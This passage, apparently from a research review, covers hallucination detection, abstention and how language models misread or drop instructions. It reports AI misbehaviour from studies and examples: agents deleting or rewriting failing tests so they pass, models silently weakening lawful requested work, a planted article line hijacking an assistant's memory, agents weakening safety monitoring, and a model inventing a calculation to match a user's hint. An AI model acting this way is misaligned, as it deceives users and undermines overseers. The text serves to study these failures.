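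Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models leaned towards answering from 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even at 1,000 times the normal strength, models still leaned towards answering some unanswerable questions. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstention.

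Removing the answering parts unexpectedly made the models more likely to answer. It also made the margin a much less reliable way to tell the two kinds of question apart. These parts therefore seem both to push the model towards an answer and to carry much of the information about whether the question has one.

The models do not use all of this information. A small classifier that read the contributions of the selected parts separately made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own margin. It also cut wrongful abstention from 32% to 13%.

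In Haiku, declining to answer is the default and recognition overrides it, whereas in these models the tendency to answer builds up first. The studies used different models, methods and kinds of question, so both accounts may be right. In both, a signal to abstain can be present but outweighed by a stronger signal to answer. Neither study shows whether the much larger models of late 2026 work the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a person's birthday.

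### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied wrong answers to answerable questions. They asked six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron, a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward networks, contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then fitted a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty for every neuron it used, which left at most 0.035% of the neurons.

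On new trivia answers, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, they were right 66% to 76% of the time. On questions about invented things, such as the maker of a nonexistent medicine, accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models, but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance.

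Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. The classifiers also worked better than chance on the base models, which suggests that the pattern dates from pretraining.

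A later study supports the detection results more than the causal ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models and reached AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.97, depending on the model and dataset. But switching off the nine neurons they found in Gemma 3 4B lowered its trivia accuracy only from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so even this small drop might partly reflect more refusals.

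The classifier's choice of neurons is also somewhat arbitrary, because many neurons carry the signal and the classifier must use few of them. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues found across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, and refitting on resampled data selected partly different ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found the same in other models, where the top 20 neurons from different refits had only four in common.

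### Semantic entropy

Users of most commercial models cannot see the activations, but they can ask a question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. Their method samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. With $P(c)$ as the probability of meaning group $c$, the semantic entropy is

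$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Suppose a model answers the birthday question five times with "3 July", "July 3rd", "He was born on 3 July", "15 June" and "1 January". The first three mean the same, so the groups contain 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the answers, and

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

Five different dates would give $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and five wordings of one date would give 0. A measure that compared only the wording would give 1.61 in all three cases. (This example uses the simple version, which counts answers. The full version also uses the probability the model gave to each text, and the two performed similarly.)

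Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on models such as LLaMA 2, using ten answers per question. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70. The researchers take this as evidence that models contain more information about gaps in their knowledge than they can report.

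The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so it cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time. It would catch the mistakes of the random model described earlier but miss those of the fixed one. Detectors of this kind can even rate a popular myth as safer than a fact. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a related detector, which measures how much activations vary across ten samples, on questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.27, far below chance, because the activations varied little when the model gave a myth with high confidence.

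Semantic entropy also did little better than chance at identifying the unanswerable questions of Nguyen and colleagues. This may be because a model that declines such a question every time has low entropy, just like one that answers a question correctly every time.

### Probes and unfamiliar data

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations directly. In its simplest form, it takes the activations $h$ at a token and computes

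$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe needs only one pass and no repeated answers. Because it trains on answers labelled right or wrong, it could in principle also detect errors that the model makes consistently.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Allowing small changes to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search and agreed with a human's in 84% of 50 cases, so the probes' true accuracy is somewhat uncertain. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics,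 which they had not been trained on.

A probe can detect hallucinations without detecting whether the model that wrote them was aware of its own ignorance. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could also detect hallucinations in text by other models. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), one model read answers that others had written from supplied documents, and a probe on the reading model's activations reached an average AUROC of 0.86 across tasks. The reading model had no access to the writer's activations, so the probe must have used signs in the text or a conflict with the document. A probe on the writer's own activations could be using the same signs.

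Detection accuracy often falls sharply on unfamiliar data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, and found that many published scores came from flawed test sets. In four of the six sets they examined, the input contained the answer to be judged. On one of these, a program that compared only the wording of answers, without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC of their own probe on that set fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

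The best probes still reached 0.91 on one set of freely written answers, so they do detect a real signal. But in a transfer test, a probe that scored 0.80 on the set it was trained for scored only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found no robust transfer in Qwen3 models for probes trained on two question sets and tested on a third. Lee and colleagues offer a reason. In each dataset they studied, most of the signal lay along a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. The directions for different datasets were roughly at right angles, so a probe that had learned one dataset's direction would pick up little of the signal in another.

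The results are mixed. Two leading probes scored only 0.46 and 0.47 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested them on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, but the 0.86 reported in *Grounding Probes* came from the same benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used just 500 examples, which may have been too few to train on. The classifier from Nguyen and colleagues also transferred better, improving decisions by about 7 percentage points on two new datasets. Users should therefore test a probe on their own kind of question before relying on it.

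### Defending an earlier answer

A wrong answer can lead to more false statements, because each token becomes input for the next. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,633 is prime and wants a yes or no before the explanation. The model has to answer before writing out any calculation. If it writes "Yes", the most probable continuation is a justification, since people who write "Yes" usually explain why. The model may then produce a false proof, even though it could have confirmed that 89 × 97 = 8,633 if asked directly. Some researchers make the separate, stronger claim that such errors must compound as a text gets longer.

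Lindsey and colleagues observed a similar effect within single sentences. They used a trick prompt to get Haiku to begin an answer it would normally refuse to give. Haiku usually finished its sentence and refused only at the start of the next one. Telling it to leave out punctuation delayed the refusal.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how long an error lasts after a model adopts it. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then had a simulated user keep insisting on a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer on 96% of the questions. When they asked again, it was right only 8% of the time in the same conversation but 89% of the time in a new one, so it hadn't lost the facts.

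Those two follow-up questions also differed in wording. In a better-controlled test on 46 of these errors, the model gave 16 correct answers when it saw the full conversation and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The full conversation included both the model's mistake and the user's pressure, so the test does not isolate the effect of the mistake.

Training models to reason may have made them less likely to stick to an error. The two Llama models in the study, which do not write reasoning traces, recovered in the same conversation about 10% of the time. The other six, which can write traces, recovered 45% to 100% of the time, although most had given in about as often as the Llama models. But the researchers had turned the traces off, and the model families differ in many other ways, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

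With traces on, a model can work through the factors of 8,633 before it answers, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to check its own work in its traces. But a model can also use a trace to justify a wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and told it that the user had already worked out a result. Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but its features showed that it had worked backwards from the user's number to find a step that would produce it. When they changed the suggested number, the written steps changed to match. Without a suggestion, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

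## What counts as misreading an instruction

A model misreads an instruction when it performs a different task from the one the person meant. Judging this requires comparing the task the person meant, the tasks their words can describe, and the task the model performed.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop tells a coding agent, "Clean up the failing tests." Tests are short programs that check whether the shop's software behaves correctly, and three that cover refunds are reporting errors. The programmer wants the refund code repaired, but the agent deletes the three tests and reports that nothing fails any more. "Clean up" can mean "remove", so the wording allows what the agent did, but the programmer didn't mean that.

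Following an instruction correctly doesn't always require matching its words, either. If the programmer had typed "clean up the passing tests" above a pasted list of errors, a colleague would notice the slip and work on the failing tests.

A competent colleague would reject deleting the tests because of evidence outside the instruction. The project's history shows that the tests passed until Tuesday, when someone changed how the code rounds refunds, and the shop still promises in its documentation that refunds are exact to the cent. Both suggest a fault in the code. Deletion could be right if the evidence were different, for example if the tests checked gift cards and the shop had stopped selling them last month.

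### Six misreadings of one request

The same request can go wrong in at least six ways:

| Kind | What the agent does | Evidence a colleague would use |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Takes "clean up" to mean "remove" and deletes the tests | The tests passed until a recent change, and the refund rules still apply |
| Missing information | Assumes all refunds are in dollars, since the request doesn't mention currencies | Last month's orders include euros and yen |
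| Implied meaning | Starts a two-day rewrite, although the programmer added "we release at five" | The deadline implies a small, safe repair |
| False presupposition | Rewrites refund code that works, because the request implies that something needs repair | The error messages show that the test database is offline |
| Excessive literalness | Changes the amounts the tests expect, so that they no longer fail | The documentation gives the correct amounts |
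| Scope taken too widely | Repairs the code, then also replaces the payment library | Neither the request nor the errors concern the library |

These kinds of misreading overlap. An agent that changes the expected amounts has read the instruction too literally and also missed the implied wish for working software.

Ambiguity and missing information are easy to confuse. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding models ask for clarification, creates both by rewriting clear problems. It turns "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" into "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", where "organize" could mean sort or group. Another problem asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list, and its rewritten version mentions the list but omits the goal, which can't be recovered by choosing between word meanings.

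An instruction can leave out information that is available elsewhere. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, one request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". It doesn't give the restaurant's name, the time or the number of people, which a good agent would look for in the user's history.

How strictly a model takes its instructions can also change between versions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompts for grading search results. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56% of the time on one dataset and GPT-5 Mini 36%, but with a different prompt the newer model did better. The researchers also examined grades, across model families, that older versions got right and newer ones got wrong. They found that the newer versions sometimes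 applied the criteria too strictly or merely matched keywords.

### Inability, refusal and dropped requirements

An agent can fail without misreading its instructions. It may understand that the refund code needs repair but be unable to repair it correctly. It may refuse to touch payment code. Or it may drop a requirement, repairing only two of three faults even though it can list all three when asked.

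Asking a model to explain the task helps distinguish these cases. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 software projects modelled on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A model first questioned a simulated client. Two separate runs then continued from that conversation, one writing the software and the other answering questions about what the client wanted.

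Across nine models, the model answered correctly but wrote failing software for 6.1% to 7.8% of requirements. Those failures look more like inability or a dropped requirement than misreading. Misreading better explains cases where the client had fully disclosed a requirement and the model still explained it wrongly. This happened with 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the initial request left out and the client later supplied in full.

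This method assumes that both runs understood the conversation the same way, which may not be true. Sarkar had 11 models list the rules and other parts of 19 real instruction files, three times each. Two lists from the same model shared only 22% of their items on average. Some of the disagreement came from different names for the same rule. Standardising the names raised the overlap to 25%, but this could not match synonyms, so the true overlap may be higher.

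A model can also interpret a request correctly and do something else without disclosing it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful workplace requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the requested work in 42.8% of cases without disclosing it, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these changes, their replies acknowledged in 75.4% of cases that the model had substituted its own judgment.

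An admission under pressure doesn't prove that the model knew what it was doing at the time. But the gap between the Claude models and the rest was widest in law, human resources, healthcare and finance, where a model might well be cautious about what it writes. An unannounced partial refusal fits that pattern better than a failure to understand does.

### Why models fill gaps instead of asking

People rarely write down everything they want. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Ordinary text has the same gaps, because writers omit what they expect readers to know. The text a model is pretrained on therefore often leaves out part of what its writers had in mind.

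Grading probably also makes models less likely to respond with a clarifying question. Most benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" would give none for a clarifying question either. Human raters who compare two replies may also prefer a finished answer over a clarifying question, since they don't see the better answer the question would have led to. It is unclear how much grading contributes.

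An agent that doesn't ask about missing details still makes a choice about each one, even if it doesn't notice. If it never considers currencies, for example, its code will treat all amounts as if they were in the same currency. Even with sensible defaults, the risk of error grows with the number of missing details. If a request leaves five independent details open and the agent's default is right 80% of the time for each, it gets all five right only $0.8^5\approx 33\%$ of the time.

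A wrong default can also survive later corrections. Neely (2026), in *The brief decides the outcome (Microsoft Research)*, summarises a study by Microsoft Research and Salesforce of 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models did 39% worse when the simulated user revealed a task bit by bit than when the first message contained everything. The models made assumptions early and kept to them despite later messages.

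Newer models seem to have less trouble with instructions spread over several messages. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models and lists these failures among those that have weakened but not disappeared.

### When to ask and when to look

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can identify it as the right response. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested eight models on conversations in which a user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. When the models chose from a list of possible replies, they usually picked one with the right approach, such as seeking clarification. They did much worse when they had to write the reply themselves, with a gap of over 35% for uncertain and revised preferences. They tended to act on the user's old preferences whether or not these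 still held.

Li and colleagues measured how much questions can help, by giving two models different amounts of information:

| Information | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and project files only | 6% | 5% |
| The same, after questioning the client | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of projects whose software passed every test. Asking questions closed more than half of the gap, but the researchers had told the models to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show how often models ask without being told to. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, delivered working software for only 67 of the 100 projects after questioning the client.

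An agent that asks about everything is not much use either. If $p$ is the probability that its default is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "clean up" means "repair". A wrong guess would waste two hours, and answering a question would take the programmer five minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 12 minutes, which is more than five, so the agent should ask. If the programmer could undo the mistake in ten minutes, the expected loss would be one minute, and the agent should go ahead. This assumes that the programmer notices the mistake and knows the answer to the question.

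Sometimes the user does not know the answer. In the main example from Liu and colleagues, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. A simple retry would therefore charge customers twice. The owner has not realised this, so the agent has to work it out from the logs.

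Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in software and research. Each task had five requirements, but the first instruction covered at most two. The agent could work out the rest from the project's files, records and experiments. The eight leading models they tested completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when given every requirement in writing. Their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they had only the partial instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64% to 11%.

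Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence about what the project needed, rather than to follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. Having them write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

The failures often came from poor use of evidence. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models. In 25, the agent invented a rule instead of using the one the project documented. In 21, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In another 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

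These tasks test more than reading. An owner who has never thought about double charges did not, strictly speaking, mean "charge each order once", although any owner would object to charging an order twice. Some of the failures are therefore failures to investigate rather than misreadings.

Agents with web search have a similar weakness. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked agents for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a travel itinerary when a museum is temporarily closed. The agents scored up to 27.5 points lower on these requests than on direct questions about the event. In more than half of the failures, the agent did not directly search for whether the relevant fact had changed.

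### Preferences that change by implication

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they like long hikes, later mentions breaking a leg, and then asks for weekend ideas. The user never takes back the preference, but most people would understand that it no longer applies.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written commentary, describes a December 2026 study of whether models notice that a user's preference has changed, with nine models and 27,720 test items. The models were almost always right when the user stated the change outright. When an event only implied it, they were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. These scores are below chance, so the models must have systematically favoured the old preference rather than guessed.

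The researchers found that the models had not simply lost the information in a long context, and that more reasoning did not solve the problem. Some models reached the right conclusion about the event in their reasoning traces but were no more likely to choose the right answer as a result, which is closer to dropping a requirement than to misreading it.

When the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points, so the low scores do not measure a fixed inability. The models may have taken the evaluation as a test of whether they remembered the user's explicit statement, in which case they partly misread the test rather than the user.

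The conversational framing also caused the opposite error, in which models overrode users' explicit preferences. A developer who used this framing to fix the first error would need to test for the second.

### Taking an instruction too widely

An assistant can also apply a preference to situations the user never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined the effects of a preference for short answers in an assistant's memory. In one experiment, the researchers edited a local news article to include a visible line addressed to AI assistants. After summarising the article, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's own preference every time.

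Gemini's later answers left out critical information in 93% of cases, compared with 21% when the same article did not include the line. The figures were 84% and 7% for DeepSeek, and 34% and 11% for a GLM model. The answers almost never mentioned that anything was missing, because the saved preference ruled out such caveats.

Saving the line was already a mistake, since the user had not written it. But most omissions also went unmentioned when the user really had asked for short answers. Someone who wants brief replies presumably still wants to know that two medicines are dangerous together. The request is about length and style, and a colleague would not take it as permission to leave out a warning.

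With agents, the same mistake can lead to actions that nobody authorised. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases where its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In the refund example, an agent asked to clean up failing tests has permission to edit the refund code, but not to change a security setting that blocks its access to the payment records, even if the tests cannot pass otherwise.

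### Is the speaker at fault?

One might object that whoever gives an ambiguous instruction is to blame for the result. The agent that deleted the tests did what it was told, and the programmer could have written "repair the refund code".

By this definition, an agent misreads an instruction when the task it does differs from the task the person meant, even if the person is to blame for writing carelessly. Contrary to the objection, the agent also had more than the sentence to go on, because it could read the project's history and documentation.

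A fairer test is to give the same request and files to several competent people. If they disagree about what to do, the request is unclear, and an agent that guesses wrong has made an understandable mistake, though it should have asked first if the stakes were high. If nearly all of them would repair the code, an agent that deletes the tests instead is at fault. The study of implied preferences made this kind of comparison, and people agreed on the intended reading over 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had experts check that an agent could infer every requirement from the project. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that most engineers would infer them.

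An analysis of real sessions suggests that users and agents often share responsibility for misread instructions. Of the useful requirements that users added after their first message, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project and would have had to ask about the rest.

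## Why models drop instructions they have understood

A model has dropped an instruction, rather than misread it, if it can state the instruction correctly but still breaks it. Researchers can test for this by continuing a conversation in two copies, as in the study of freelance software projects. The user asks the next question in one copy and asks for a list of the rules in force in the other. Using separate copies keeps the list from reminding the model to follow the rules.

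In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on conversations that each began with one lasting rule, such as ending every reply with its exact word count in brackets, and continued for several turns without mentioning it again. The models failed 79 of 875 checks. In 70 of those failures (88.6%), they could still restate the rule.

That share is hard to interpret, because a reply also counted as a failure if it kept the rule but answered the current question badly. Zhu and Yuan scored rule-keeping and answer quality separately for 70 replies. Thirty failed overall, but 17 of those had kept the rule. Only three of the 13 replies that broke the rule came from a model that could restate it.

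A more convincing follow-up test left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model, and used rules that a program could check. After 50 turns, the other six models broke the rule in 7 of 72 cases and restated it correctly in all seven. Five of the seven involved rules that required the model to count parts of its own reply. A model can correctly restate that a reply should have 50 words and still miscount, so this test rules out forgetting and misreading, but not an inability to follow the rule.

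### Many requirements at once

In 2025, even the leading models failed to meet every requirement in a long list. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. The two strongest, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest quickly fell to between 7% and 15%. Most errors were omitted words rather than words used in the wrong form.

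Newer models do far better. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026) and found that current models could include all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

But 99% of 5,000 words still leaves about 50 missing, which matters to a user who needs every requirement met. If a model meets each of $k$ requirements with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, then

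$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

If a model meets each requirement independently with probability $p=0.95$, it meets all the requirements in a list of ten about 60% of the time and in a list of twenty about 36% of the time.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 requirements at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven requirements it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three requirements or fewer. Failing one requirement was only weakly related to failing another (average correlation 0.07), so the formula's assumption that failures are independent is roughly right.

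The value of $p$ also falls as the list grows. Across all models, the average success rate for a requirement was about 71% on its own and 41% as one of eight. In an older test, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's code stayed within a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required keywords in a reply but can't meet seven mixed requirements at once. This is probably because it can add keywords one at a time, whereas a rule such as an exact word count depends on everything else in the reply. Vasileva found that each added requirement reduced compliance with rules about structure twice as much as with rules about word choice. Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words instead of 50, which suggests that the models had understood the requirement. Asking them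 to plan first did not help.

IFBench tests whether models can follow requirements they weren't trained on. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) because models scored highly on an older test of 25 requirements but did much worse on new ones. It combines 300 real user requests with 58 kinds of requirement that a program can check. These cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting and copying, plus a category of custom rules. One requirement is to write two statements for every question. Grok 4.3 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

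A model can rank high in general ability and still score low on this test. Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, reported in May that leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Scores clustered by model family, which Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes partly to companies training more heavily for coding and tool use. Training can also change the score while the architecture stays the same. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for meeting checkable requirements, its score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

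Training therefore explains most of the current differences in how many requirements models can follow. Small error rates compound in any system that makes independent mistakes, not only in transformers. The transformer architecture may matter more for rules that involve counting.

### An instruction far back in the text

The architecture has a clearer role when an instruction is a long way from the reply. All the tokens that an attention head can draw on share a total weight of one, so a longer text means more competition. Suppose a single token carries the rule, and its score exceeds that of every other token by $\delta$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the exponential of the other tokens' score gives the weight of the important token among $n$ tokens:

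$$w=\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n-1}$$

Suppose one token's attention score is higher than the others, which are all equal, by $\delta = 5$. Then $e^{\delta}$ is about 148, and the token gets $148/(148+999)$, or 13%, of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it gets only 0.15%. To keep 13% in the longer text, its lead would have to be 9.6, because the lead must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

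Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this. If the scores in an attention head stay within a fixed range, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. They also showed that the scores stay within such a range in an ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary. To illustrate this, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The model was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 54% with 1,024 and 12% with 16,384. Making the softmax sharper when attention was too spread out raised the last two figures only to 58% and 14%.

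Full-sized models are less vulnerable than this example, partly because training can give the right token a larger lead. Veličković and colleagues ran a 4,000-token file through the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The average gap was 5.8, but the largest was 32.7. If a token had a lead that large over all the others, no existing context window would be long enough to dilute it noticeably. (Its lead over a typical token would usually be smaller than its lead over the lowest-scoring one.)

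A model also has many heads, and one that reliably attends to the rule may be enough. Early layers can copy information about the rule to tokens nearer the reply, where later layers can retrieve it. Most instructions are longer than one token. Among 100,000 tokens, twenty that each had a lead of 5 would together receive 2.9% of the weight, compared with 0.15% for a single such token.

Some newer designs reduce the number of tokens competing for attention. In the layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro that attend to at most 2,048 selected positions, a selected token with a lead of 5 would get at least 6.8% of the weight however long the text was. But the learned component that selects the positions might leave that token out.

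Models differ widely in how well they use information from far back in a conversation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use evidence from earlier turns. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its correct answers when the evidence was 80,000 tokens back, while the open models lost considerably more. The test measured recall, which is easier than obeying a rule throughout a reply. Distance makes the task harder because of the architecture, but how much harder depends on how strongly training has taught the model to favor the right tokens. For the best models, distance alone seems to do little harm at these lengths.

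### Requirements that arrive over several messages

Models perform worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit, which could reflect a loss of ability or of consistency. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft and Salesforce study, measured both by simulating each conversation repeatedly. It defines "aptitude" as the score in a good run and "unreliability" as the gap between good and bad runs. Splitting up the task reduced aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, according to the summary in *SeDT* (2026).

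Suppose a model scores 90 in a good run and 65 in a bad one when it gets the full instruction at once. Changes of that size would reduce the good run to about 76 and the bad run to about 23. The model can still do the task fairly well in a good run, but a user can't rely on getting one. Laban and colleagues found that models kept to their early assumptions and gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so requirements in the middle had less effect.

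The balance between the two kinds of loss depends on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models that answered from memory lost aptitude but were no less consistent. When a search system supplied documents, the models' worst runs became much worse, while their best runs stayed about as good.

Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models, and all of them did worse when the request arrived in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.14 (OpenAI's Luna) and 0.22 (a Qwen model). A high score on the complete request did not guarantee a small drop. In programming, later requests can also undo earlier work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs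 lost some behaviour that had been correct.

The evidence here suggests that models drop instructions because of how they are trained. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained existing models to handle split-up requests and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance without a new architecture. The smallest model then performed worse on complete requests.

### Old information that competes with new

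When a user changes a preference, both the old and new versions remain in the conversation. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model uses the wrong one. In one dialogue, a user's preferred learning style changed from visual to reading, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual" when asked for the latest choice.

The updates did more harm than the length of the text. In a simpler test, the researchers repeatedly gave one variable a new value within a prompt. When they left out these updates, the same model was almost always right, however much unrelated text they added. With the updates, it made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable.

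Softmax helps to explain this. Suppose attention is divided only among the current value and $k$ old ones, and the current value's score leads each of the others by 1. Its share is then

$$\frac{e}{e+k}$$

The current value gets 73% of the attention weight when there is one old value, but 25% when there are eight. The eight old values together then outweigh the current one, even though it still has the highest score. Unrelated text does less harm because its tokens usually have much lower scores.

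Qwen2.5-7B still represented the current value when it answered with an old one. A probe reading its activations just before those answers assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. On wrong answers, the model also gave the old values a larger share of its attention. Guo and colleagues then shifted attention towards the current value in five small open models, which corrected most of the errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. The experiment shows that attention affects which value a model gives, but the method is not a general solution because a separate program had to identify the current value first.

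Stronger models can handle many simple updates. When one variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. More complicated histories still caused errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to work out the current state of a warehouse or a software release process from a log of 2,048 operations, Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18, although nine of the Opus replies ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state instead. Answering from the log takes a long chain of dependent steps, so these failures may have more to do with computation than with selecting the wrong value.

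The architecture clearly contributes to the problem of outdated information, because old and new values compete within the same softmax. Training determines how much more weight the newest value gets than the older ones, and the better results of GPT-5 and Gemini suggest that this difference can be large enough for simple cases.

### Rules that should last

Most of the seven models that Zhu and Yuan tested followed a standing rule fairly well over twelve turns. GPT-5.4 passed 94.4% of its 125 checks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 62.4%. The average pass rate was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. Most of the failures therefore came from weaknesses that particular models had from the start, rather than from a gradual decline.

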